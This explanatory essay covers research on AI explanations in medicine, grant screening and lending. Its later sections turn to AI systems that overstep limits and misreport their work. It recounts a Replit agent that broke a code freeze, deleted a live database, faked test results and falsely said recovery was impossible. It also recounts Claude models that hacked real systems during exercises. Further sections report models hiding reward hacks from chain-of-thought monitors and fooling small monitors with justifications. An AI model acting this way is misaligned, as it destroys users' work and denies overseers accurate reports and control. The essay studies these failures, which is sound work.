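*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right (73% of cases) and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. By these figures, explanations help on balance if the AI is right more than about 44% of the time (4.9/11.2), and the net benefit at its actual accuracy was about 3.3 points. The students treated the AI with explanations as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. If users keep doing this as a system gets worse, they will be slow to lose faith in it.

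Khanna and colleagues estimate that "selective transparency" would produce $2.59 billion a year in healthcare value, compared with $1.82 billion for explaining everything. The selective approach would require knowing in advance where the AI is likely to be wrong, and it could conflict with laws that give people a right to an explanation.

### Physicians who lost little when the AI was wrong

Xu and colleagues' second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They had to name the skin condition in each photograph in their own words, and the photographs covered 34 conditions. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. With advice from an AI that was right about 79% of the time, their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points.

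The physicians improved most with the bare prediction (25.8 points) and least with the language-model paragraph (17.7 points), the reverse of the order among lay people. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports this result as clinicians performing best without an explanation, but the 8.1-point gap could easily be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4.4 points in favour of the paragraph.

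Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, regardless of what accompanied it. Xu and colleagues describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall": doctors use the explanation to test a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form one. That may well be true, but the physicians' accuracy also had very little room to fall. If the cases the AI got wrong were about as hard as the rest, giving up every right answer would have lowered their accuracy by only 11.5 points, so it could not have fallen by 21 points as the lay people's did.

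The physicians also passed up a lot of good advice. Copying the AI's answer every time would have made them about 79% accurate, but their first answers were right only about 33% of the time. When Xu and colleagues counted any of a physician's top three answers, accuracy rose to about 60%, so many physicians apparently listed the AI's diagnosis below their own. This caution protects the first answer from the AI's mistakes but also keeps out most of its corrections.

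To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues gave the same cases to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", defined as getting no case right when the AI was wrong. But this definition also includes people who ignore the AI and don't know the answer. A physician who was right 11.5% of the time and never looked at the advice would still have about a three in four chance of missing all of the two or three cases that the AI got wrong. Students may count as deferential more often because they know less dermatology.

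The paragraph did clearly benefit physicians in one way, because their confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they had it (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI), even when the AI was wrong. A doctor who knows that a diagnosis is uncertain can ask a colleague or order a test, though the experiment allowed neither.

### Radiologists who did better with reasons

The strongest evidence for explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists were given 20 cases each. Every case had a short written description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group had no AI. The others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked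 list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first answer) | +2.5 | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 30.4% |

Where the last column gives a range, the two figures are for wrong diagnoses with correct and incorrect explanations. GPT-4 never gave correct step-by-step reasoning for a wrong diagnosis.

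Step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 points over no AI and by 7.2 points over the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. It clearly did so compared with the ranked list, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the plain diagnosis. Its advantage over the plain diagnosis came from cases where GPT-4 was right. When the diagnosis was right but the accompanying text contained mistakes, radiologists followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% without it.

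Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it slightly more accurate, with 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. If radiologists follow correct advice about 90% of the time, the extra correct case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct and still found an advantage for the reasoning. But the advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, where radiologists scored 95.8% with the ranked list and 94.0% with the reasoning. They note that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format of the advice mattered most.

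Even on a cautious reading, radiologists did not accept more errors when they saw the reasoning than when they saw the diagnosis alone, whereas the paragraph about moles led lay people to accept more. Part of the reason may be that radiologists could check the reasoning. In one case, a 59-year-old woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, masses in her liver and damage to her spine. GPT-4 diagnosed a melanoma that had spread from the eye and cited each of these facts. A radiologist can find them all in the case description and knows how such cancers spread. This fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they let people verify the answer.

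The conditions also differed less than in the skin study, because even the "plain" diagnosis came with about 63 words of text on average, often a paraphrase of the case. The experiment therefore mostly compared short explanations with long ones. Length alone can't explain the result, because the ranked lists were longer than the step-by-step reasoning and did worst.

The result also does not show that a reasoning trace is safer than a post-hoc explanation. In the example Spitzer and colleagues print, the "step-by-step" text opens with the diagnosis and then lists the evidence for it, much as a post-hoc explanation would.

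The ranked list was less safe than its mention of alternatives might suggest. Arguments on both sides had helped readers in earlier experiments, but here GPT-4 put the diagnosis it rated most likely first and explained why the others were less likely. In three of the 20 cases, the right diagnosis was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities.

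### Expertise and the order of judgement

Explanations have also helped some specialists in other studies. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared how well 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma when an AI gave only its predictions and when it also explained them. With explanations, their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Individually, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

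Khanna and colleagues' results seem to contradict the idea that expertise protects people. Explanations did the most harm to competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves, whose accuracy fell by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong. Overconfident novices gained the most, 9.9 points overall. These results may still be compatible with expertise protecting people, because knowledge gives a reader more right answers to be talked out of but also makes a bad argument easier to spot. A capable student who is unsure has many right answers to lose and may not yet have the experience to reject a plausible argument. The physicians in the skin study were nearly always wrong without help, so they had few right answers to lose.

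Whether people see the AI's advice before or after forming their own judgment might also matter. In both of Xu and colleagues' experiments, some participants made their own diagnosis first, while others saw the AI's first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same either way. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when they saw the AI's diagnosis first, but this could have been chance. Among physicians who got the language-model paragraph, the share was 19 points higher. But the 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of format and order, with only about 19 in each, so that difference is three or four doctors.

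Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice, and Xu recommends that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but helped little afterwards. Both could be right if early advice has more influence, whether it is good or bad. Having doctors answer first also leaves a record of how often they and the AI disagree, and a rise in disagreement could prompt someone to investigate whether the system is failing.

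### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

Doctors can often learn the true diagnosis eventually, but people who screen proposals for new projects have no correct answer to check against later, and they often have to judge quickly. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which holds competitions for projects that tackle social problems. In it, 228 reviewers (72 experts and 156 community screeners) made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject 48 real entries to a global health competition. One group worked without AI, another saw recommendations from GPT-4, and a third saw the same recommendations with a written rationale. The researchers judged the decisions against those of four human experts.

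*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes the latest version of the study, in which recommendations without rationales improved reviewers' decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Rationales made reviewers especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, including when the expert panel would have let it through. The researchers, whom Wright quotes, think the rationales discouraged useful overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

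The researchers' view of the experiment has changed considerably. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 conference abstract by Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, reported that rationales swayed subjective judgements at every level of expertise. An early draft of the full paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), described rationales as prompting closer scrutiny and more overrides. In the 2025 conference paper, Lane and colleagues called the result an "oversight paradox" because rationales increased compliance without improving decisions, although both groups with AI still did better than people working alone. In the latest version, only the group given recommendations without rationales did better than people working alone. All four accounts analyse the same decisions from one experiment, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

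According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the latest version, both groups with AI agreed with its recommendations about 75% of the time, compared with 54% for reviewers who never saw them. Tracking only agreement would have missed the problem, because the rationales changed which recommendations reviewers followed. Reviewers who saw the rationales let fewer weak proposals through but rejected substantially more good ones.

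Wrong rejections are also harder to discover than wrong approvals. A weak proposal that passes the first screening goes on to further reviewers, who may ask why it passed, while a good proposal that fails is usually not reviewed again. Similarly, the bank in the earlier example will find out if a borrower defaults but not if someone it refused would have repaid. An explanation that makes people more willing to reject therefore adds to the errors that an organisation is least likely to trace back to its AI.

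These results may not carry over to other kinds of screening. The researchers suggest that rationales might be useful in checking for fraud or defects, where rejecting or investigating too readily does less damage. Also, "better" decisions here means only decisions closer to those of the four experts, who could be wrong about an unconventional idea.

MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* warns that persuasive rationales may lead reviewers to dismiss unusual ideas with high potential, but MIT Solve continued to use AI. The report also finds that novices benefited most from AI help, and that a screening tool halved the time needed for the more than 2,900 applications MIT Solve received in 2025 without lowering quality. Reading them all by hand would have taken over 190 hours. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* explains that the tool estimates each application's chance of passing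 and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Saving that much time is a strong reason to keep a system, whether or not it explains itself.

### Loan reviewers who declined explanations

In all these experiments, people got an explanation whether or not they wanted one, but Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, let participants choose. They acted as loan officers and decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get a real, interest-free loan of $10,000. An AI had rated one borrower a low risk and the other a high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see the ratings but only about 45% the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

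Participants who earned a bonus when the loan was repaid were more eager than others to see the ratings but more likely to avoid the explanations, especially if they knew the explanations might involve race and gender. In a version of the experiment that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people with no stake in repayment. The difference almost disappeared when the explanations contained arbitrary details instead of demographic ones. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance by people who wanted the profitable prediction but did not want to learn that it might be discriminatory.

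People were more likely to override the AI when explanations revealed that it had penalised women or non-white borrowers. GPT-4's rationales had the opposite effect on MIT Solve's reviewers. Chan's explanations disclosed which facts had lowered a borrower's rating, whereas GPT-4's rationales were arguments for a recommendation. Explanations like Chan's can expose a fault, but the people who profit from the system have the least reason to look at them.

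A second experiment removed the question of fairness and still found that people undervalued explanations. The AI had rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the applicant had spent two years out of work. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then found out, for free, that the applicant had spent that time studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason for the rating, the rating was probably wrong. But participants were then willing to pay 25.6% less. The amount rose only when the experimenter walked them through the logic, in which case it increased by 23.7%.

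The loan officer in the bank example could make the same mistake. An officer who already knows about the nurse's career may see no point in asking why the program refused the loan.

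## AI monitors that read a model's reasoning

A monitor is an AI model that checks another AI model's outputs or reasoning. Chan's loan officers could skip the explanation, but a monitor reads whatever its operator gives it, and it can read every reasoning trace that a busy system produces. Monitors are the best argument that articulate systems are easier to catch, because models quite often write down what they are doing wrong.

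A coding agent asked to fix a program that fails its tests might instead rewrite the tests so that they always pass. The test results would look fine, and the agent's report might too, but its reasoning trace may contain the plan. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of what models have written while misbehaving, including "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". One model tricked by instructions planted on a web page wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", whereas a system without readable reasoning would have left a record of only the transfer.

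Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, think reasoning traces are revealing partly because models need them. A language model writes its text in small pieces, passing information up through a fixed number of layers for each piece. A result from an upper layer can get back to the lower ones only if the model writes it down and reads it in again. Any calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can handle therefore has to use the text as a scratchpad. Models also tend to write out their reasoning on easier tasks that don't require it. This tendency is a weaker safeguard, since a model could lose it without becoming less capable. Korbak and colleagues expect that many of the most severe harms would take enough planning to require the scratchpad, but they call this an open question.

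Reading the trace might have helped in at least one serious incident. In the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models, an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. This is the developer's own judgement after the fact. The incident also shows that a readable trace doesn't help if the monitor is off.

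### Monitors with and without the reasoning

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used GPT-4o to monitor a more advanced model for reward hacking while they trained it on coding problems. Reward hacking means earning a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. GPT-4o caught far more of it when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

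Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, made the comparison across a much larger set of tests. They scored each monitor by multiplying two rates:

$$\text{score} = \text{share of misconduct flagged} \times \text{share of good conduct cleared}.$$

A monitor that flags at random half the time scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. With GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, scores were middling when it saw only the model's actions and final answers, and significantly higher when it saw only the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a summary of the same work, says more strongly that watching actions and outputs alone "far underperforms" reading the reasoning. Scores also tended to rise with the length of the reasoning, so models that wrote more were easier to catch in these tests.

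A monitor with a good score can still raise many false alarms, because the score doesn't depend on how rare misconduct is. A hypothetical monitor that flags 80% of misconduct and clears 90% of good conduct would score 0.72. If 100 of every 100,000 actions are misconduct, it raises 80 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about one alarm in 126 is real. Korbak and colleagues point out that such a monitor may still be useful if an alarm merely makes the model try again, which takes little effort. If staff have to read every alarm, they will probably stop taking them seriously well before they reach the first real one.

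### Justifications that persuade a small monitor

The trace can also contain an excuse. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied models that broke written rules while arguing in their reasoning that they had kept them. One model reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would lead to change. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, in which the reasoner starts with a conclusion and plays down whatever counts against it.

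Howe and Carroll's monitor was Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model the same size as the ones it checked. It judged each answer twice, once with only the rules and the answer, and once with the reasoning as well. In all five settings, it flagged some violations from the answer alone but approved them after reading the justification. These reversals increased as motivated reasoning became more common. When they used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable Google model, the reasoning misled the monitor in only 0 to 2 of about 60 cases.

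The experiment shows that reasoning can make a monitor worse on particular cases, but it doesn't show whether the small monitor did worse overall. Howe and Carroll counted the violations it caught without the reasoning and missed with it, but did not report those it missed without the reasoning and caught with it. The models were also breaking the rules more often by the end, so Howe and Carroll's count could have grown even if each justification was no more persuasive than before.

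The obvious remedy is to use the larger monitor everywhere, but it is slower and more expensive, which Howe and Carroll say is why developers commonly use small ones. A developer could have a small monitor pass suspicious cases to a larger one, but this fails if the small one has been persuaded that a case isn't suspicious. More capable models can also refuse to judge harmful material. When Howe and Carroll first tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges of motivated reasoning, both refused to score most of the harmful material, even after being told that it was for safety research.

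A monitor that is rarely misled by a model's reasoning may simply flag too many answers. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to check six open models that had received misleading hints with their exam questions. The monitor missed few answers that relied on the hints, but it also flagged many answers from models that had not followed them. For Qwen3-14B, they measured this over-sensitivity at 54.7%.

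That figure is the product of how often the monitor flagged an answer and how often the model kept its original answer. If these rates are averages over all the answers, the product is misleading. Suppose a hint changes 25% of answers and a perfect monitor flags exactly those. The formula gives an over-sensitivity of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%, when the true figure is zero. But a product of 54.7% is possible only if the monitor flagged at least 54.7% of the answers, and the hints changed only about 20 to 27% of answers, depending on the model. Many of the flags must therefore have been false alarms. Yang, Wu and colleagues think the monitor was reacting to suspicious wording rather than to what the model finally did. If so, a model that openly considers a temptation and rejects it will look worse than one that never mentions it.

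They also found the opposite mistake. In one example, a model openly and accurately wrote that it had relied on a hint it should have ignored, but the monitor classified this as a reasonable use of the information and didn't flag it.

### Explanations of an energy forecast

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that post-hoc explanations can mislead AI judges too. The study used forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, which a conventional program made from the previous seven weeks' consumption, the time of year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then put the calculated effect of each factor into prose, much as in Pratama and Tseng's loan system. The same two models acted as judges, who always had the underlying numbers but only sometimes had the prose.

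In the most relevant experiment, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the consumption figures, making them too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. The judges classified each forecast as reliable or unreliable. They flagged 30% of the forecasts based on corrupted figures when given no explanation and 15% when given one. The table shows these results as acceptance rates, with the discrimination measure *d′* and the criterion *c* calculated from them.

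| Shown to the judge | Normal forecasts accepted | Corrupted forecasts accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 95.0% | 70.0% | 1.12 | −1.08 |
| Numbers and explanation | 98.3% | 85.0% | 1.09 | −1.58 |

By these figures, the judges could tell good forecasts from bad ones about equally well in both conditions, and the explanations mainly made them more willing to accept any forecast. The *d′* values are rough, since they depend on only ten judgments in which a normal forecast was wrongly flagged. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern with judges of image questions. Lukassen and colleagues describe their own result differently, saying the explanations reduced the judges' ability to flag unreliable forecasts. The difference matters because an operator may be able to correct for a lenient judge by setting a stricter standard, which wouldn't help with a judge that had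 lost the ability to tell the forecasts apart.

The operator would first have to notice the problem, and overall accuracy could hide it. The explanations raised accuracy on normal forecasts by 3.3 points and lowered it on corrupted ones by 15. If fewer than about 18% of forecasts were corrupted, a judge with explanations would therefore be more accurate overall while catching half as many of the bad forecasts. (The 3.3-point gain could be due to chance, so the 18% is only a rough guide.)

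The explanations faithfully described which figures had moved the corrupted forecasts. Lukassen and colleagues had expected that a language model might notice that the consumption figures made no sense for the season, but the explanations presented them as ordinary. A faithful account of bad data is little help when it contains nothing that strikes the reader as odd, such as "zero years in work" in the bank example.

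Lukassen and colleagues also tested whether the mere presence of text affected the judges, by giving some of them an explanation written for a different week. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the mismatched one, while accuracy hardly changed (45.0%, 47.9% and 45.8%). They conclude that text raises confidence regardless of its content. This is plausible but not firmly established, because the effect of the mismatched text narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051).

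The control also used a different task, in which judges estimated the size of the forecast's error, so it can't show that any text at all would have halved the detection of corrupted forecasts. Cai and colleagues did test mismatched reasoning on a task where judges accepted or rejected answers, and it made the judges more suspicious.

These results are compatible with OpenAI's because the two kinds of text provide different information. A trace that includes "Let's hack" gives the monitor information it might never infer from the finished code. The prose about electricity only restated numbers the judges already had, so it could change how the forecast came across but added no evidence. It did not improve their accuracy in any of the five experiments.

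### Evidence on faithfulness

A monitor can get new evidence from a reasoning trace only if the trace reflects some of what the model is doing. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls reasoning traces a boon for safety researchers, but warns, based on such tests, that the traces don't always reveal what the model is thinking.

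In Yang, Wu and colleagues' version, models readily acknowledged and corrected their earlier mistakes but often did not mention outside hints, especially those involving restricted information. Larger models were not always better. On ethics questions, these restricted-information hints swayed 66.4% of answers from the smaller Qwen3-4B and 82.1% from Qwen3-14B. When models gave longer explanations, they concealed less and the monitor missed fewer hint-driven answers, while methods that shortened the reasoning to save computing time made concealment worse. This agrees with Guan and colleagues' finding that longer traces are easier to monitor.

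The most favourable evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in which Mayne and colleagues tested 18 leading models and found that a model's explanation of one answer helps an outsider predict its other answers. This is particularly useful for finding systematic faults. A tester who reads that the bank's program refused someone for having "zero years in work" can predict that it will refuse other people with missing records, and then check. But even the best models' explanations corrected only about a third of wrong predictions, so a fault may exist even if no explanation mentions it.

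Developers' own measurements are also mixed. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's documentation for its latest models consistently shows some unfaithful reasoning, but less in the more powerful models. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggests that the model reasons less faithfully than an earlier one in some situations. Because the companies use different tests, these findings don't show whose models are more faithful.

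A trace doesn't have to be complete to be useful for monitoring. Korbak and colleagues compare it to the activity in one layer of a model, which is informative but isn't the whole process. One accurate sentence about rewriting the tests is enough to start an investigation, even if the rest of the trace is padding. But a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence that the model did nothing wrong, so Korbak and colleagues warn that monitoring could create a false sense of safety.

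Faithfulness isn't sufficient either. Howe and Carroll note that motivated reasoning can accurately record how a model reached its answer and still mislead the monitor, just as a person can sincerely talk a friend into a bad decision. Making traces more faithful would do little about this, because the monitor has to be able to recognise a bad argument.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Even a very good monitor depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing, and training can discourage this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened by accident at Google, when a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to a model's written reasoning during training. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

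According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the 61% is the fall in how often the model used words associated with hacking, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, about 89 were mentioned in the reasoning and 11 were not. By the end there were 126, of which about 80 were mentioned and 46 were not. On this estimate, the number of hacks mentioned fell by only about 10%, while the number not mentioned roughly quadrupled.

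Anyone who judged the run by the model's language would have thought the penalty was working. Google could count the silent hacks only because it also had evidence from the solutions. This was one small run, not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The cause is fairly clear, though, because talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer exposed to the penalty. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

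Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training can favour motivated reasoning even when nothing scores the reasoning directly. In a simple version of the argument, breaking a rule earns a model an extra reward *g*, and an imperfect monitor catches the violation with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *L*. Breaking the rule pays on average whenever

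$$g > qL.$$

If a violation brings an extra reward of 1 and getting caught brings a penalty of 5, training favours violations when the monitor catches fewer than one in five. Below that rate, reasoning that treats the rule as an obstacle leads to more reward than reasoning that takes it seriously, so training can reinforce that reasoning along with the violation. A better monitor catches more violations, but Baum expects further training to make models better at avoiding detection.

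Baum's argument is theoretical, but some experimental evidence suggests that reasoning can become misleading without anyone penalising its contents. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports models that learned to hack while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. This mismatch appeared when the experimenters added a common training penalty that was not designed to make the reasoning look good.

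Korbak and colleagues say that pressure can also come from readers. If developers show people the reasoning and then train on their ratings, models may learn to produce reasoning that people like. Publishing traces would let users spot and report problems, but it would also give companies legal and reputational reasons to make the traces look safe. Korbak and colleagues therefore make no recommendation on whether to show them to users. The reader-friendly summaries in commercial chatbots may therefore have one advantage despite what they leave out, because the company can polish the summary and leave the underlying trace alone.

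New designs could also reduce models' need to write down their reasoning. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without a written trace than earlier models could. The documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* attributes the decrease to the trace containing less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. According to Davies and Bearman, press reports say that Astra's design lets it do more of its reasoning internally, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. Google says that Gemini 4 Argon is also harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning remains legible and informative.

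Korbak and colleagues had suggested that a developer whose model became harder to monitor during training might go back to an earlier version. OpenAI measured a decrease in monitorability in Astra, published the result and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitoring.

A more capable monitor can help with only some of these problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejected nearly all the excuses that the smaller Llama model had accepted, because the bad arguments were visible in the reasoning. By the end of Google's accidental experiment, the reasoning did not mention more than a third of the hacks, and any monitor would have had to find those in the solutions themselves.

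## The Replit agent that wrongly said its damage could not be undone

When a coding agent breaks something, the easiest way to find out what happened is to ask it. Jason Lemkin did this in July 2025, after an agent deleted his company's live database. The agent came from Replit, whose website lets people build software by describing what they want. The agent wrongly replied that the data could not be recovered.

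Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) follows his posts about it. On 12 July he described building a prototype in a few hours. By 17 July he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly subscription and was delighted with the product. The next day he complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported a unit test (an automated check on a small piece of code). In a later video he described a database of 4,000 invented people.

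Lemkin had also declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent ran database commands anyway and wiped the live data. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin discovered the loss and asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. It answered yes and listed what it had done. It also wrote that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of this one, but Lemkin then found that the rollback worked.

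Most of this account comes from Lemkin's posts and his screenshots of the agent's messages. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed only part of it.

| | Lemkin reported | The agent wrote | Masad said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The agent wiped the live database during a freeze | It had, including 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies | The agent deleted live data, which "should never be possible" |
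| Fake data and test results | The agent used them to cover up bugs | An apology email that Lemkin considered partly untrue | Nothing in his quoted remarks |
| Recovery | The rollback worked | A rollback was impossible | Replit had backups |
| Cause | The agent ignored its instructions | It "panicked instead of thinking" | Replit was now separating test databases from live ones |

The counts of lost records that Fortune and others reported apparently come from the agent's own message. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", but *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post quoting an article about Masad's side of the story, says Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days. Some of the contacts may have been older than the app.

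Lemkin noticed the deletion himself, so the agent's fluency did not hide it, but that fluency may have helped to keep him as a customer. Tom's Hardware reports that, after a day of complaining about fake data, he was still positive about the agent, partly because of its writing skills. He resumed work after the deletion, and on 20 July he reported that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds. He had other reasons to continue, since he liked how quickly he could build things and had already spent hundreds of dollars.

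### How long the false statement delayed recovery

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* says the agent's claim delayed recovery but doesn't say for how long. The Stack, a technology news site, reproduces Lemkin's 18 July post announcing the deletion. LatestLY, an Indian news site, also dates his post about the successful rollback to 18 July, while The Register dates it to 19 July, a difference that time zones could explain. The delay was therefore less than two days and may have been only a few hours.

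Replit's documentation could have exposed the agent's error sooner. The Stack quotes a passage saying that a rollback reverses "any database changes", but the passage also says that a rollback affects the "development environment", so a careful reader might still have wondered whether it would restore live data. Trying the rollback was the surest way to find out. The documentation also says that a rollback discards the AI's conversation, so anyone who wants the agent's messages as evidence should save them first.

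California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* repeated the agent's false statement after it had been corrected. The story said that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, though it also reported Masad's statement about backups. A less persistent user might have believed the agent and started rebuilding the database by hand. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement instead of relying on it.

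### Why the agent's account is not a log

A computer writes a log entry when it runs a command, and the entry doesn't depend on what anyone later asks. An agent's account comes from a language model, which generates words likely to follow the conversation so far. That conversation often includes the agent's commands and their output, so the model may describe those correctly. But whether Replit could restore an earlier copy of the database depended on the platform, and the model could have determined this only from the relevant documentation or with a tool for checking. Without either, "impossible" was a fairly likely answer, since deleting a database is often permanent when there is no backup.

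The agent's confession is the same kind of text. It said it had panicked, as a person who had wiped a database might, but that doesn't show that anything like panic produced the commands. Lemkin's question had already mentioned the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze, and the agent's answer repeated all three. When he asked it to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, it answered 95. The number had no agreed scale, and the agent had also described the data as unrecoverable, which would make the damage look worse than it was.

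Yang and colleagues found that most of the claims that coding agents withdrew had overstated how well the work had gone. Replit's agent misreported a test, but it then exaggerated the damage it had done by saying it could not be undone, which an agent trying only to look good would have had no reason to do. A simpler explanation is that each statement fitted the conversation at the time, although nobody has published an examination of the model that could confirm this.

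### Investigators who believed Claude's reasoning

In 2026, Anthropic's investigators relied too heavily on a model's account. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left them connected. Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because Claude's reasoning regularly described the internet as a simulation. In a reassessment published on 9 September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

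In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a package of malicious code to PyPI, a public site for Python add-on software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. In its reasoning, the model clearly treated the evidence it saw as real for only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, those copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems.

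The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to upload the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. Describing the question as a private note that the operators would not read raised the rate of such admissions from 13% to 27%. When the model conceded some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

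The model's statements about its surroundings also had little connection with its actions. In one experiment, it said its target might be real in about 11% of runs, and stronger evidence of a real internet raised that to 88%. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs either way. It abandoned its original route for uploading the package only when it was told explicitly that it had reached a live host on the public internet.

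In September, Anthropic concluded that Claude had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, which calls for changes to its training as well as properly disconnecting it from the internet. Anthropic had first thought that Claude simply mistook the internet for a simulation, in which case disconnecting it would have solved most of the problem. Publishing the correction took 41 days, though Anthropic says its haste to disclose the incidents had limited the first analysis.

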